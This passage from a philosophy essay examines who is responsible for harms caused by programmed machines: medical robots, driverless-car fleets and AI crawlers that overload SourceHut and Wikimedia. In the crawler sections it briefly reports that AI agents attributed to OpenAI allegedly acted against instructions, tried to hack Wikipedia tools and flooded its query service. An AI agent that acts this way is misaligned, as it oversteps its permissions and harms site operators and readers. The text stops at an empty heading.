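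Present machines have no obligations, although the thesis gets some of its appeal from the thought that a machine ought to do whatever a person ought to do, since the effects are the same. As Judith Jarvis Thomson pointed out, a toaster ought, in a sense, to toast bread. But in that sense an autonomous weapon ought to fire whenever an authorised officer tells it to, even at a civilian. Only the programmer has moral duties here, and unlike a driver, she gives the cars a disposition. A car disposed to brake sharply for pedestrians may never do so, or may do so five times.

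### Rules that people know about

It can be right to acquire a disposition to do something wrong. Parfit argued similarly that someone whose dispositions are visible to others can be better off if they are disposed to act against their own interests. Francis and Karhu imagine a police department that replaces its hostage negotiators with robots programmed to respond to any kidnapping by immediately killing everyone in the room, including the hostages. If every would-be kidnapper knows this, there will probably be no kidnappings, so it may well be permissible to program the robots this way. But once someone has been taken hostage, nobody may order a robot to kill everyone in the room.

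This argument relies on the effects a rule has before any machine carries it out, and those effects may be bad. If pedestrians know that the cars will always stop, some will step out more carelessly, so a rule that would be best in each emergency might cause more of them. The argument also works only for rules that people know about. A robot with a secret instruction to shoot hostages does not deter kidnappers, and a billing company that hides its rounding cannot claim any benefit from how customers respond to it.

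### The medical robot

Francis and Karhu's other argument starts from the programmer's ignorance of who will gain and who will lose, and does not depend on anyone knowing the rule. Three unconscious patients, Ali, Bianca and Annabelle, have the same rare disease and the blood types A, B and AB. The disease will soon reach the same stage in all three, and that stage is equally likely to be A, B or AB. Each stage is harmless to the patient with the matching blood type and kills the other two. A medical robot can give a drug to all three patients or to none. The drug saves the two patients who would otherwise die, but kills the one who would otherwise live.

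| Stage reached | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| A | Bianca and Annabelle die | Ali dies |
| B | Ali and Annabelle die | Bianca dies |
| AB | Ali and Bianca die | Annabelle dies |

In Case One, a human operator controls the robot and knows which stage the disease has reached. If it is the A stage, giving the drug means killing Ali, who would otherwise have been fine, to save the other two. Most people think this is wrong, including many who would turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. In Case Two, the operator doesn't know which stage the disease has reached. Without the drug, each patient dies in two of the three stages, and with it in only one. The drug therefore cuts each patient's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3, and giving it seems permissible. In Case Three, the disease has not yet progressed, and someone must decide irrevocably whether the robot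 will give the drug once the disease progresses. The risks are the same as in Case Two, so it seems permissible to program the robot to give the drug. But the stage will be known by the time the robot gives it, and a human operator would not be allowed to give it at that point. If these verdicts are right, the Reduction to Acts Thesis is false.

One objection is that the programmer already knows enough to rule out giving the drug. She knows that the disease will reach one of three stages and that, whichever it is, giving the drug would be wrong if she knew the stage. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve's Principle of Full Information generalizes this reasoning. If someone knows that she would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state of the world, she should rank them that way now. By this principle, giving the drug is wrong in Cases Two and Three because it is wrong in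 Case One.

Francis and Karhu reply that few people who share common-sense views about killing can accept the principle. Many people think that one death is worse than any number of headaches. Delivering millions of painkillers puts extra vehicles on the road, and these are bound to kill at least a few people. If someone with this view knew who would die, she would prefer to stop the deliveries. The principle implies that she should want to stop them even without knowing this, but hardly anyone wants that.

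They also argue directly for giving the drug, following Caspar Hare. Case Four has three drugs, each affecting a different patient. Ali's drug cuts his risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3. Giving it is like performing a dangerous operation on an unconscious man whose cancer is even more dangerous. The Principle of Full Information does not forbid it, because the drug saves Ali in two stages and kills him only in the third. The same is true of Bianca's drug and Annabelle's, whether or not the others have had theirs. So the operator may give all three, which has the same effects as giving the single drug in Case Two.

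The step from giving each drug to giving all three deserves suspicion, since the engineer who started one machine a day also reasoned from single steps to the whole series. But his steps added up to agony for the same victims, whereas Ali's prospects are no worse after Bianca and Annabelle have had their drugs than before. Once the operator has given all three, she does know that she has killed exactly one person. A surgeon who operates on enough cancer patients knows much the same thing, and nobody thinks she should have stopped operating. The argument seems sound if what matters is how an act affects each person's prospects.

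Utilitarians can avoid the dispute because they would give the drug in Case One as well. Francis and Karhu cite John Harsanyi's result that, given a few minor assumptions, only utilitarians can consistently accept both the Principle of Full Information and the claim that one should do whatever is in everyone's prior interest.

### Does the machine's own act need a justification?

Johann Frick would object that the programmer is using the robot to avoid a demand for justification. Under his Decomposition Test, people may adopt a procedure only if the action at every stage can be justified to each person at that time. Frick applies the test to the actions of programmed machines as well as those of people. When the robot injects Ali with the drug that kills him, nobody could justify the injection to him.

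Frick supports the test with a case in which a machine selects ten of a hundred paralysed children by a fair lottery, performs lethal experiments on them, and uses the results to cure the other ninety. Even if a 90 per cent chance of a cure is worth the risk to every child, starting the machine seems wrong. According to Frick, this is because the machine will do something to ten particular children that nobody could justify to them.

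Francis and Karhu test this explanation by changing the order of events. Suppose a doctor presses a button that kills ten of the children at random, then uses their bodies to find the cure. None of the children objects to their body being used after death, so nobody has a complaint about that stage, and pressing the button gives every child the same favourable odds. Frick's test should therefore permit the procedure, but it seems just as wrong as the first one. The wrongness must come from something else, perhaps from killing children in order to use their bodies. In Francis and Karhu's view, a machine's behaviour needs no further justification once someone has justified every human action that led to it, including the decisions to program and deploy the machine.

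That answers Frick, but it makes the moral assessment depend entirely on the human decisions. The two experiments also show that good odds for everyone are not always enough to justify a decision. Francis and Karhu claim only that such odds count in its favour.

### From one car to a hundred thousand

Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves propose a different reason for letting machines do what people may not. They suggest that as harms and benefits become less likely, the constraint against harming might weaken faster than the probability of the harm falls, while the reasons for providing a benefit weaken only in proportion to its probability. Killing one person to cure a billion headaches would then be wrong, but it might be permissible to impose a 0.01 per cent chance of death on someone for a 0.01 per cent chance of curing the headaches. They add that driverless cars will very rarely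 face a conflict between respecting rights and producing the best result, so a programmer could ignore the constraint when she writes a rule for such conflicts.

Francis and Karhu doubt that reasons against harming behave so differently from reasons to benefit. Their more damaging reply is about fleets. If one car has a 0.01 per cent chance of ever meeting the conflict, the chance that it never will is 0.9999. If a company sells 100,000 such cars and their chances are independent, the chance that none of them meets it is

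0.9999^100,000 ≈ 0.000045,

or about 0.0045 per cent. The company should expect about ten such conflicts. At only 6,900 cars or so, it is already about as likely as not that at least one will occur. A hobbyist who programs a single car might be able to rely on Talbot and colleagues' proposal, but a manufacturer cannot, because it decides once for the whole fleet.

The proposal survives this calculation if the constraint depends on the risk to each potential victim rather than on the chance that somebody will be a victim. If ten deaths fall at random among 50 million road users, each person's risk is one in five million, even if it is certain that some people will die. But this version excuses the maker only because every person's risk is small, so it fails if the same few people bear most of the risk.

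The number of cars matters even without any constraint on harming. In a Stanford University seminar abstract, Karhu lists the difference between doing something once and doing it many times as one way in which the morality of programming may differ from that of acting. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, shows how such a difference can arise with risk. A driverless car is approaching a person who is stumbling at the roadside. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 per cent chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a crash that kills two people in another car. Changing lanes has the lower expected number of deaths, 0.002 against 0.003. Many drivers would still stay in their lane to rule out killing two people, and Thoma finds that neither irrational nor immoral.

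A designer who settles 100,000 such choices at once expects 300 deaths if the cars stay in lane and 200 if they change lanes. Thoma puts the chance of more than 250 deaths from changing lanes at about 0.7 per cent. It would be very hard for the designer to defend the caution that seems reasonable in a single driver. These figures assume that the choices are independent, which they may not be if the cars share software errors.

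Thoma thinks this makes it harder to divide responsibility between designers and users. It seems unfair to blame a user for a crash when the car was following a rule that makes sense only across the whole fleet. It seems just as unfair to blame a designer for the extra hundred deaths if she was asked to build cars that choose as cautious drivers would. But only the designer faces the choice between 200 deaths and 300. Unless the law or the users take that choice away from her, she can't defend the worse total by saying that each car behaved as a reasonable driver might.

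### How a car that is not an agent can do harm

These arguments concern which rule the programmer may choose. Whether she *does* the harm that follows is a separate question, and *The New Trolley Problem* (Woollard, 2023) gives the most detailed account of it. In Woollard's theory, someone does harm when an unbroken chain of substantial facts links their behaviour to the harm. Most substantial facts are positive, as when Bob pushes a boulder and it rolls down the hill and crushes Victor. If the boulder is already rolling and Bob doesn't park his car in its path, the only link is the absence of his car, and he allows the harm.

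Woollard thinks this difference matters because people's bodies and possessions belong to them. A constraint against doing harm protects Victor's body from interference by others, and permission to allow harm means Bob does not have to put his body and belongings at other people's service whenever they need them. Both protections have limits, but without them neither man's body would really be his own.

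A pedestrian's body belongs to her whether a person or a computer is driving the car that hits it. But the constraint against doing harm was meant for agents, and lightning, which is not an agent, does not violate anyone's rights. Talbot and colleagues think that driverless cars are closer to natural disasters than to human agents, because the cars have no consciousness and so no beliefs or desires to act on. Woollard replies that people can do harm through objects that are not agents, even while doing nothing themselves. One example is Quinn's passenger, who chooses not to stop a train. According to Quinn, the passenger does harm because he has control over the train and intends it to keep going.

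Woollard doubts that explanation. In one of her examples, a man sees a log rolling towards his enemy and could block it with a stone, but doesn't because he wants his enemy hurt. He has control and a bad intention, yet he seems only to allow the injury. In another example, a driver's car skids towards a pedestrian and the driver, frightened or distracted, doesn't swerve. This driver does harm without intending to. She suggests that he counts as doing harm because people treat a car as an extension of its driver's body.

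No such understanding exists yet for driverless cars, and Woollard thinks there may be no single correct one. Society could adopt a convention by which the programmer, the owner or the user counts as doing what the car does. It could also treat the car as an agent, even though it isn't one. She regards either as a legitimate extension of existing practice. Others see less need for a convention. Christian List argues that a driverless car could be designed to make moral judgements and be responsible for what it does, much as a corporation can. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, also attributes fairly sophisticated agency to such machines. But according to Woollard, he holds that a machine acts under supervision if people can adjust its settings and switch it off, and that its supervisors can be responsible for what it does.

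Woollard rejects outright the convention that the constraint against doing harm does not apply to driverless cars. Suppose a driverless car is taking a dying passenger to hospital along a narrow road, and a pedestrian is trapped in front of it. If the car stops, the passenger will die, and if it drives on, it will crush the pedestrian. A human driver would have to stop, and it is hard to believe that a driverless car may carry on. Some constraint against doing harm must therefore govern how people program the car. The case is good evidence about what the car should do, but weaker evidence about who has done wrong if it drives on. If society treats only the car as the agent, the pedestrian's rights can be violated even though no human counts as having killed her.

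### Whether the maker does, enables or allows the harm

Suppose a maker has 100,000 driverless cars on the road, and each has a 0.01 per cent chance per year of coming up behind a cyclist who swerves round a parked van. The software doesn't brake in time, so about ten cyclists die each year. The maker may have *intended* the cars not to brake, because hard braking bruises passengers. She may have *foreseen* from her tests that a new setting, meant only to stop the cars from braking at shadows, would miss some cyclists. Or the deaths may have been *unforeseen*, because careful tests found nothing and the fault appears only in low winter sun.

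If the maker does what her cars do, she kills the cyclists in all three versions, just as the frightened driver does harm without intending it. Woollard's definition also suggests this, since the maker installs the software, the car drives on, and it hits the cyclist. A customer who starts the car without knowing about the braking rule is like the people who thought they were switching on heaters. The three versions differ in what could justify or excuse the deaths. If even a dying passenger does not justify running over a pedestrian, nothing could justify the intended deaths. The foreseen deaths might be justifiable if needless braking causes pile-ups that would kill more people, including cyclists. A maker who did not foresee the deaths, and could not reasonably have foreseen them, lacks the knowledge that blame requires, although the cyclists' families may still have a claim to compensation.

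She might instead say that she only *enabled* the deaths, by supplying something that another agent used to cause them. Some philosophers, including Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland, treat enabling as a separate category between doing and allowing. The category suits cases in which someone else makes an informed choice. Francis and Karhu, adapting an example of Robert Sparrow's, describe an autonomous weapon that selects its targets liberally because its programmers built it on the explicit understanding that it would be used only where there were no civilians. If an army then uses it in a populated area, the army is mainly at fault. Similarly, if the cars have an "assertive" setting and an owner turns it on knowing that it endangers cyclists, he does the harm and the maker enables it. A maker who offered the setting in order to get cyclists killed would be his accomplice. One who merely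 foresaw such deaths would be a culpable supplier, and one who could not have foreseen them would bear little blame.

When no owner has made such a choice, the maker has enabled nobody. The passenger may be asleep in the back seat, and most of these philosophers think the car is not a moral agent. If the maker is only an enabler, ten cyclists die every year and nobody has killed them. A company could also make itself look like an enabler by adding a menu that hardly anyone opens and making the dangerous setting the default, but it would still have chosen how most of its cars behave.

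The remaining description is that the maker *allows* the deaths by not correcting the software. That would be true of a rival firm that noticed the fault and kept quiet. It is not a plausible account of the maker who intended the rule or foresaw its results, because she put it into the cars herself. It comes closest to the truth when the deaths were unforeseen. Until she discovers the fault, she has no chance to correct it, and afterwards the question is whether she does. But her position then resembles that of Hanna's poisoner, who can still warn the person about to drink the tea, more than that of a bystander. (Harms that agents cause against their instructions, as the OpenAI agents did at Hugging Face, put more strain on all three descriptions.)

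Even if a maker only allowed harm, that would do little to reduce its responsibility. Woollard considers an empty driverless car that could save a crowd of pedestrians by blocking a skidding motorcyclist, who would die. Geoff Keeling thinks requiring this would be too demanding. Woollard leaves open whether killing the motorcyclist is permissible, but argues that if it is, requiring it need not be too demanding, because nobody has to put their own body at risk. The programmers must make the car respond in some way, and programming it to intervene need not be more work than programming it to brake. Permission to withhold money or machinery is much weaker than permission to withhold one's body, and a company that must repair its software risks only money and machinery. The case is different if the car has a passenger, who has a claim not to be endangered in a vehicle being used to rescue others.

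### When an update could stop the deaths

Suppose the maker has found the fault and can send a repair to every car overnight. At ten deaths a year, a five-week delay leads to about one more death. Some delay may be justified, since a hasty repair could put a new fault into all 100,000 cars. But she is to blame for any longer delay under all three descriptions of what she does. If she does what the cars do, she is like the driver who doesn't swerve. If she enables owners to use a dangerous setting, she is still supplying it when she could withdraw it. If she allows the deaths, she is failing to prevent them when she could do so with little sacrifice.

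Whether the maker does harm or merely allows it affects what she must do when the repair is expensive. Suppose the repair will take a year to develop, and until then the only way to stop the deaths is to take all the cars off the road, which would bankrupt the company. Someone who merely allows harm can say that there is a limit to what she must give up to prevent it, but someone who does harm usually cannot. A driver whose brakes have failed must park the car even if he will lose his job for being late. If the maker is in the driver's position, she must take the fleet off the road, unless human drivers would replace it and kill even more people.

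Updates also create a difficulty for Francis and Karhu. They argue that the robot's programmer may set it to give the drug because she doesn't know which patient will die. Once the disease has progressed and she can see that it will be Ali, it seems she ought to stop the robot. But it is irrational to program a machine to do something while expecting to prevent it later. One of their answers limits the argument to machines that nobody can override, which would exclude most cars that receive updates. Another is that a decision that was fair at the time may deserve respect afterwards. They compare it to dividing resources among ten people. An equal division gives everyone 10 units of well-being, while an unequal one gives eight people 12 and two people 5. If a fair lottery assigns the places in the unequal division, each person can expect 10.6 units on average. They suggest that it is right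 to honour the result of such a lottery, even though the two losers would now prefer an equal division.

The difficulty doesn't arise for most software updates. An engineer who reconsiders the braking rule a year after its release still doesn't know which cyclist will be next, any more than the original programmer did. But the difficulty does arise for a remote operator who watches a car's camera and can take over the brakes. He sees a particular cyclist in front of the car, so he is in the same position as the operator in Case One.

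### When the same people always lose

The best defence of a rule that kills some people is that it reduced everyone's risk, including theirs. In the medical robot's case, this defence works if the three stages are equally likely, but it can fail if they are not. Let p be the probability of the A stage. Without the drug, Ali dies if the disease reaches any other stage, so his risk is 1 − p. With the drug, he dies if it reaches the A stage, so his risk is p. The drug is therefore in his interest only if p is below one half. At p = 0.8, with the other two stages equally likely, the drug raises Ali's risk from 20 to 80 per cent and cuts Bianca's and Annabelle's from 90 to 10 per cent each. One patient still dies instead of two, but the program can no longer be defended to Ali as being in his interest.

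A fleet can produce the same pattern on a large scale. Suppose that 10 million people use the roads, 200,000 of them in wheelchairs, and that human drivers kill one in every 100,000 people a year in both groups, or 100 people in total. Driverless cars halve the risk for people who don't use wheelchairs, but raise it fivefold for those who do, because the cars recognise wheelchairs poorly. Deaths fall from 98 to 49 in the larger group and rise from 2 to 10 in the smaller one. The total drops from 100 to 59, so the average person is much safer. The ten wheelchair users are statistical victims because the maker cannot predict who they will be, even though she knows which group they will come from.

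*The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) quotes two principles from Germany's ethics code for automated vehicles. One makes licensing depend on "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", which this fleet achieves if harm means total harm. But the other gives the purpose of such vehicles as improving safety for all road users, which the fleet fails to do. Maximising expected value, the standard way of designing machines to make risky choices, doesn't help because, as Thoma notes, it treats certain harm to one person as no worse than tossing a fair coin to decide which of two people suffers it.

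A defender of the fleet could argue that nobody knows before birth whether they will need a wheelchair, so from that standpoint the cars improve everyone's prospects. But this reasoning can justify almost anything that lowers the total harm. Francis and Karhu mention a machine that kills healthy people at random and uses their organs to save several others. Most people find this abhorrent, yet it could also be in everyone's interest before they know who will be killed. Francis and Karhu's own argument assumes much less, since the patients' prospects really were equal when someone had to decide, whereas the maker of the cars has to ignore who uses a wheelchair, which she and the wheelchair users already know.

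She has a better argument if the fleet makes wheelchair users safer too, but by less than it could. Suppose it cuts their risk by a fifth and everyone else's by half. The cars are then in their interest compared with human driving, but not compared with software that recognises wheelchairs properly. Francis and Karhu don't have to choose a baseline because the medical robot case has only two options, but a manufacturer nearly always has a third. If better software is available at a reasonable cost, the improvement on human drivers doesn't justify making this group bear the remaining risk.

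A maker may not know at launch that the losses will fall on one group. Wheelchair users make up 2 per cent of the population, but in the fleet that raises their risk fivefold they account for ten of the 59 deaths, compared with about one if the risk were even. Anyone who looks at the first year's records will notice this. From then on, each new version of the software that keeps the fault leaves the deaths concentrated among wheelchair users, whom the maker could have protected even without knowing their names.

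## AI crawlers that overload shared websites

The engineer and the car maker each controlled every machine that did the harm, but AI crawlers collect web pages for several firms that do not coordinate and often compete. A website may easily handle any one firm's crawler but fail under their combined traffic, and its owner can't hold any single firm responsible for the total load.

### What the crawlers do to a site

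SourceHut hosts open source software projects. In March 2025, its founder, Drew DeVault, reported in *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face* (DeVault, 2025) that crawlers were sending it requests from tens of thousands of internet addresses, most of them home connections. No address made more than one request in any period he tried to measure. The crawlers imitated ordinary browsers and requested some of the pages that take a server the most work to produce, such as the complete history of a project's code. They also ignored robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner tells crawlers what to leave alone. SourceHut was having dozens of brief outages a week, and for months DeVault had spent between 20 and 100 per cent of his time each week dealing with the crawlers.

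K. Ryabitsev-Prime, who works on the systems behind kernel.org, the home of the Linux kernel, confirmed DeVault's account and said he too was usually busy dealing with bots. In August 2026, SourceHut (2026) was still reporting outages caused by crawlers.

However, one operator can send a single crawler through ten thousand home connections, so many IP addresses don't necessarily mean many operators. In that case, that operator alone would plainly have caused any outage. DeVault's account is good evidence of the harm, but it doesn't show how many operators were involved or who they were.

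The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, has better measurements. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, reported that the bandwidth used to download media files had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024. They attributed most of the growth to programs that collect pictures for AI models from Wikimedia Commons, a library of 144 million free files. They also found bots produced at least 65 per cent of the traffic that was most expensive to serve, but only about 35 per cent of page views.

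A bot's request can be dearer than a person's because of caching. The Foundation keeps copies of recently requested pages in data centres around the world, close to readers. If a thousand people in one region open the same article in an afternoon, the first request travels to the core data centre and the copy it leaves behind serves the other 999. If a crawler opens a thousand articles that hardly anybody reads, up to a thousand requests travel to the core. On the Foundation's figures, a bot's page view led to about

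(0.65 / 0.35) ÷ (0.35 / 0.65) ≈ 3.4

times as much expensive traffic as a person's. This is only a rough ratio, because page views are not the same thing as traffic and 65 per cent is a minimum.

Caching can also fail with human readers. Slides the Wikimedia Foundation presented in 2025 give the example of a big event, such as the announcement of Pope Leo XIV that May. Many people request the same article while editors keep changing it, so the stored copies keep going out of date.

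Newer figures are mixed. In October 2026 the Foundation still cited the 50 and 65 per cent figures, dating them to 2025. *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (Tarkowski and Valdelli, 2026) reports that bots now account for 35 per cent of all traffic, about the same as before. Monthly views by bots that identify themselves fell from 5.9 billion in October 2023 to 3.5 billion in March 2026. Unidentified automated views rose from an average of 0.9 billion a month to a peak of 4.5 billion in September 2025, and have since eased. The clearest change is therefore towards bots that hide what they are, which the Wikimedia Foundation's *Quo Vadis, Crawlers?* (2026) also describes. By March 2026 the Foundation was blocking or slowing about a quarter of all automated requests because the crawlers behind them broke its rules.

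### Crawling for training and fetching for a user

A firm that collects pages to train a model does so on its own initiative, with nobody waiting for a particular page, and can usually spread the work over weeks or skip files it already has. An AI agent that looks something up for a user is more like a browser, since the user wants the answer now and might have visited the site anyway. Tarkowski and Valdelli name both as causes of the growth in machine traffic but don't say how much each contributes.

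Who is responsible depends on whether the requests come from answering users' questions or from collecting training data. Suppose a million people each ask an assistant one question, and the assistant opens 20 pages to answer each of them. The users share some responsibility because they chose to ask, but the operator decided how many pages to open. If five pages would have worked as well, 15 million of the 20 million requests are due to the operator's decision alone. A training crawl has no users to share responsibility, so all of it falls on the firm and whoever it hires to do the crawling.

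### What readers, volunteers and donors lose

Readers lose access to pages, usually briefly. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page had more than 2.8 million views in a day, which the Foundation's servers could handle. But quite a few people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and network traffic doubled. Some of the Foundation's connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some users. Mueller and colleagues blame the steady load from scrapers, which had used up capacity that the Foundation kept for surges like this. Defences against scrapers also affect readers. DeVault's filters sometimes mistook users for bots and turned them away, and many sites now make visitors prove that they are human.

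The people who maintain the sites lose time. DeVault put off high-priority work on SourceHut for weeks or months, and Wikipedia volunteers clean up after bots that edit pages as well as read them.

Wikipedia's donors each lose a little of what they gave. Jimmy Wales, its co-founder, complained in an interview quoted in the Daily Dot's *It's really not fair* that donors don't give money to subsidise AI companies. A draft of the Wikimedia Foundation's plan for 2026–27 puts the number of donors at about 7.7 million. If crawlers cost the Foundation an extra $1 million a year, each donor would lose 13 cents' worth of the good their gift was meant to do. This resembles the version of the billing fleet that took $3.65 from each of 100 million customers. DeVault is closer to the shopkeepers, since the requests together took up much of his working life. On McMahan's view, this makes his complaint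 far more serious than any donor's.

Wikipedia is also losing visitors. Tarkowski and Valdelli report that human page views in the first five months of 2026 were 11.7 per cent lower on average, and fewer visitors may mean fewer new editors and donors. The Foundation attributes the fall to social media and to search engines and chatbots that answer questions directly, so it would probably continue even if crawlers stopped overloading Wikipedia's servers.

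### When one firm among several is a cause

If we hold a firm responsible only when the server would have stayed up without its crawlers, we may clear every firm, even though their crawlers together overloaded the server. The NESS test avoids this problem because it counts an act as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual acts that was enough for the outcome.

Suppose a server fails when its load goes above 100 units, and three firms, Ash, Birch and Cedar, crawl it at the same time.

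| Ash | Birch | Cedar | Total | Does the server survive without Ash? | Is Ash a cause under NESS? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 50 | 120 | No | No |
| 10 | 60 | 35 | 105 | Yes | Yes |
| 55 | 60 | 50 | 165 | No | Yes |

Ash sends 10 units in both of the following cases. In the first, Birch sends 60 and Cedar sends 50, which is enough to crash the server without Ash. Ash plus only one of them comes to 70 at most, which is too little. No combination that is enough to crash the server needs Ash, so Ash is not a cause. In the second case, Birch and Cedar send 60 and 35, which total only 95, and Ash's 10 units bring the server down.

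If Ash expands to 55 units while the others send 60 and 50, the server would still crash if any one firm stayed away. Under the test, all three firms are causes, because any two send enough to crash the server and no firm sends enough alone. The test therefore improves on asking whether the server would have survived without a particular firm, which would identify no cause here.

*An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2012) treats causing an outcome as only one of three conditions for being responsible for it. The party must be an agent capable of planning and of telling right from wrong. Its act must have been a cause of the outcome, as judged by the NESS test. It must also have had a reasonable opportunity to do something less likely to make it a cause. If this last condition instead required the power to prevent the outcome, nobody would be responsible for the server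 crash, because with loads of 55, 60 and 50, no firm could have kept the server up by itself. But each firm could have avoided contributing to the overload by waiting until night, so all three are responsible if companies can be agents in the relevant sense.

The verdicts become harder to accept when firms know the total load but not who is sending it. A firm can often estimate the total, because a struggling server replies slowly or returns errors. Say that Ash sends 10 units and works out that the total is 120. Ash is not a cause if the other 110 units come from Birch and Cedar. But if they come from eleven small firms that send 10 units each, Ash is a cause, because any eleven of the twelve firms are enough to crash the server, at 110 units, while ten are not, at exactly 100. If the eleven small firms then merged into two, Ash would stop being a cause even though no crawler had changed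 its behaviour. It is hard to believe that Ash's responsibility for an outage depends on other companies' mergers.

Counting units of load instead of firms removes this oddity. Ash's 10 units, Birch's 60 and 31 of Cedar's add up to 101, just enough to crash the server, and it would stay up if any one of those units were missing. Richard Wright, the legal scholar who named the NESS test, divided up pollution in this way. But Ash is then a cause even when the others send 60 and 50 units, which contradicts the first row of the table. Every reader who opened a page before the crash is also a cause of it, and the people who watched the Carter debate were causes of the slow hour.

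That seems right, as long as causation doesn't have to settle who is to blame. The site exists for readers, and a reader who wants one page can hardly request less. A firm can slow its crawler, reuse what it has already collected or go elsewhere. So if we count units, blame depends mostly on Braham and van Hees's last condition.

If the server is already down when Ash's requests arrive, they didn't cause the crash, although they may keep the server from recovering.

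The scrapers behind a real outage can be harder to identify than the table suggests. On 7 May 2026, scrapers overloaded the Wikidata Query Service, which lets anyone search Wikimedia's database of facts. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), engineers limited the heaviest scrapers they could see in a sample of one request in 128, but the outage lasted through the weekend. On Monday they searched the full logs, found another scraper that the sample had missed, and limited it too. The rate of failed queries then returned to normal.

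That scraper was evidently necessary to Monday's overload, after the engineers had limited the others. This doesn't show how much each one contributed on the first day, when all of them were running. The Foundation's own software also contributed. The overloaded service throttled its own updates, so its data went out of date, which slowed editing on Wikidata. This is a reason to redesign the software, as the engineers planned to do, but it doesn't excuse anybody for flooding the service.

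The log doesn't include the name of any firm. In October, the Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) stated that agents the Foundation believes OpenAI ran had made hundreds of thousands of queries to this service and may have contributed to a partial outage in May. Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems* reported that OpenAI was reviewing the activity with the Foundation but had not verified that its agents contributed to the outage. The evidence supports no stronger claim than the Foundation's, even though the Foundation owns the servers and searched its records for months of activity.

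### Complicity and the pie

Under Kutz's account of complicity, everyone who intends to do their part in a joint project is accountable for it. This works well within a firm, where the engineer who writes the crawler, the manager who sets its speed and the buyer who rents home connections to disguise it are all doing their part in one project. The account may also extend to the companies that sell those connections, if they know what their customers do with them. English criminal law goes further and treats anyone who helps with a serious crime as if they had committed it. Kaiserman (2021), in *Against Accomplice Liability*, argues for abandoning that kind of liability.

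Ash, Birch and Cedar have no joint project, and each would be happier if the other two stopped. For unstructured harms like this, Kutz proposes a weaker principle, that people who knowingly share in a practice with bad results can see themselves as participants of a sort. AI firms share a practice of collecting whatever they can reach, but so does a firm that makes only a few requests a minute under its own name. The weaker principle gives little help in distinguishing that firm from one that sends 60 units through disguised connections. If the three firms agreed to ignore every robots.txt file, Kutz's main principle would apply to them, and Ash could no longer defend itself by saying that it sent only 10 units.

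In *Responsibility and the 'Pie Fallacy'*, Kaiserman (2021) argues that how responsible someone is for an outcome depends only on facts about that person, the outcome and the relations between them, not on how responsible anyone else is. On this view, even without an agreement between the firms, each one does not become less responsible just because more join in. People who think otherwise commit the pie fallacy. They picture a fixed amount of responsibility for each outcome, like a pie, so that a bigger slice for one party leaves less for the rest.

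Suppose Birch sends 60 units and Cedar sends 50, and together they crash the server. Now suppose the 50 units come instead from readers following an election. Birch does the same thing, with the same knowledge, on top of the same load. If responsibility were a pie, Birch would share it with Cedar in the first case but have all of it in the second, since the readers did nothing wrong. Birch would then be more responsible merely because the rest of the load came from innocent people. Kaiserman's view avoids this result because it doesn't treat responsibility as a fixed total to be divided. It also removes the puzzle Thompson left about an organisation's failures, where the harm could exceed everyone's fair share of blame, since without a fixed total there is no blame left over.

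On this view, other firms' *conduct* can still matter. If Cedar's load falls from 50 to 35, Ash's requests become necessary for the crash, which changes Ash's relation to the outcome. But Ash can't claim to be less to blame because Cedar is also to blame.

This seems to me the wrong place for any firm to look for an excuse, since firms that neither coordinate nor know one another's loads, but do know the total, don't need a joint project to be responsible. Birch knows that the server is failing and that it is sending a large part of the load. It could end the outage by halving its requests, which would bring the total from 120 down to 90. It doesn't have to know Cedar's name to know this. Ash can't end the outage, because the others would still send 110, and it has less to answer for. But that is because of what Ash itself did and could do, not because there are two other firms to blame.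 (Whether Ash's 10 units also did some expected harm depends on the threshold argument about the butcher's customers.)

The firms can all be seriously to blame for the outage, but the compensation still has to be divided among them. If the outage cost the site's owner $8,000, she should get $8,000 in total, not $8,000 from each firm.

### The firms' side

Wikipedia's editors chose licences that let anyone copy their work, including for profit. Tarkowski and Valdelli, who criticise the AI firms, concede that a model trained on Wikipedia and used by hundreds of millions of people should count as a success by the original logic of free knowledge. Someone who gets a correct answer from such a model has benefited from Wikipedia even without visiting it. A firm could add that it only copied what the licences let anyone copy.

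The licence covers the articles and pictures, but not unlimited use of the servers that deliver them. As Mueller and colleagues put it, "Our content is free, our infrastructure is not." SourceHut takes a similar position. Its terms, quoted in *You cannot have our user's data* (DeVault, 2025), allow automated collection for archives and open-access research. The value of a model can justify copying Wikipedia, but it hardly justifies crashing the server if a gentler method would produce the same copy.

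Commentators disagree about whether crawler operators could have obtained the content with less strain on Wikipedia's servers. Simon Willison, a software developer, sees no excuse for crawling Wikipedia, since it offers bulk downloads. Those downloads cover its text, but there had been no public bulk download of Commons media files for over a decade, as the Wikipedia editor HaeB pointed out in a comment on the Foundation's post, reprinted in Wikipedia's newspaper, *The Signpost*. Media files account for much of the increase in bandwidth. The Foundation's guiding principles also support copying its content for any purpose, and HaeB thought that the Foundation had neglected its own responsibilities.

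The permitted route was also slow. In April 2025 the Foundation asked that bots download media at no more than 25 megabits per second, or about 270 gigabytes a day. At that speed, a collection of 500 terabytes would take about five years to download. A firm that wanted every picture could argue, with some justification, that it had no *reasonable* opportunity to get them without causing harm.

Mueller's reply in the same discussion weakens this defence. Bots were also scraping content that the Foundation already supplied in bulk or through its paid service, because companies prefer one tool that works on every website. The missing download could at most excuse a firm for crawling faster than the Foundation liked, but not for disguising its crawler as thousands of home users, a practice that SourceHut and the Foundation both report.

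### What limits, names and payment would change

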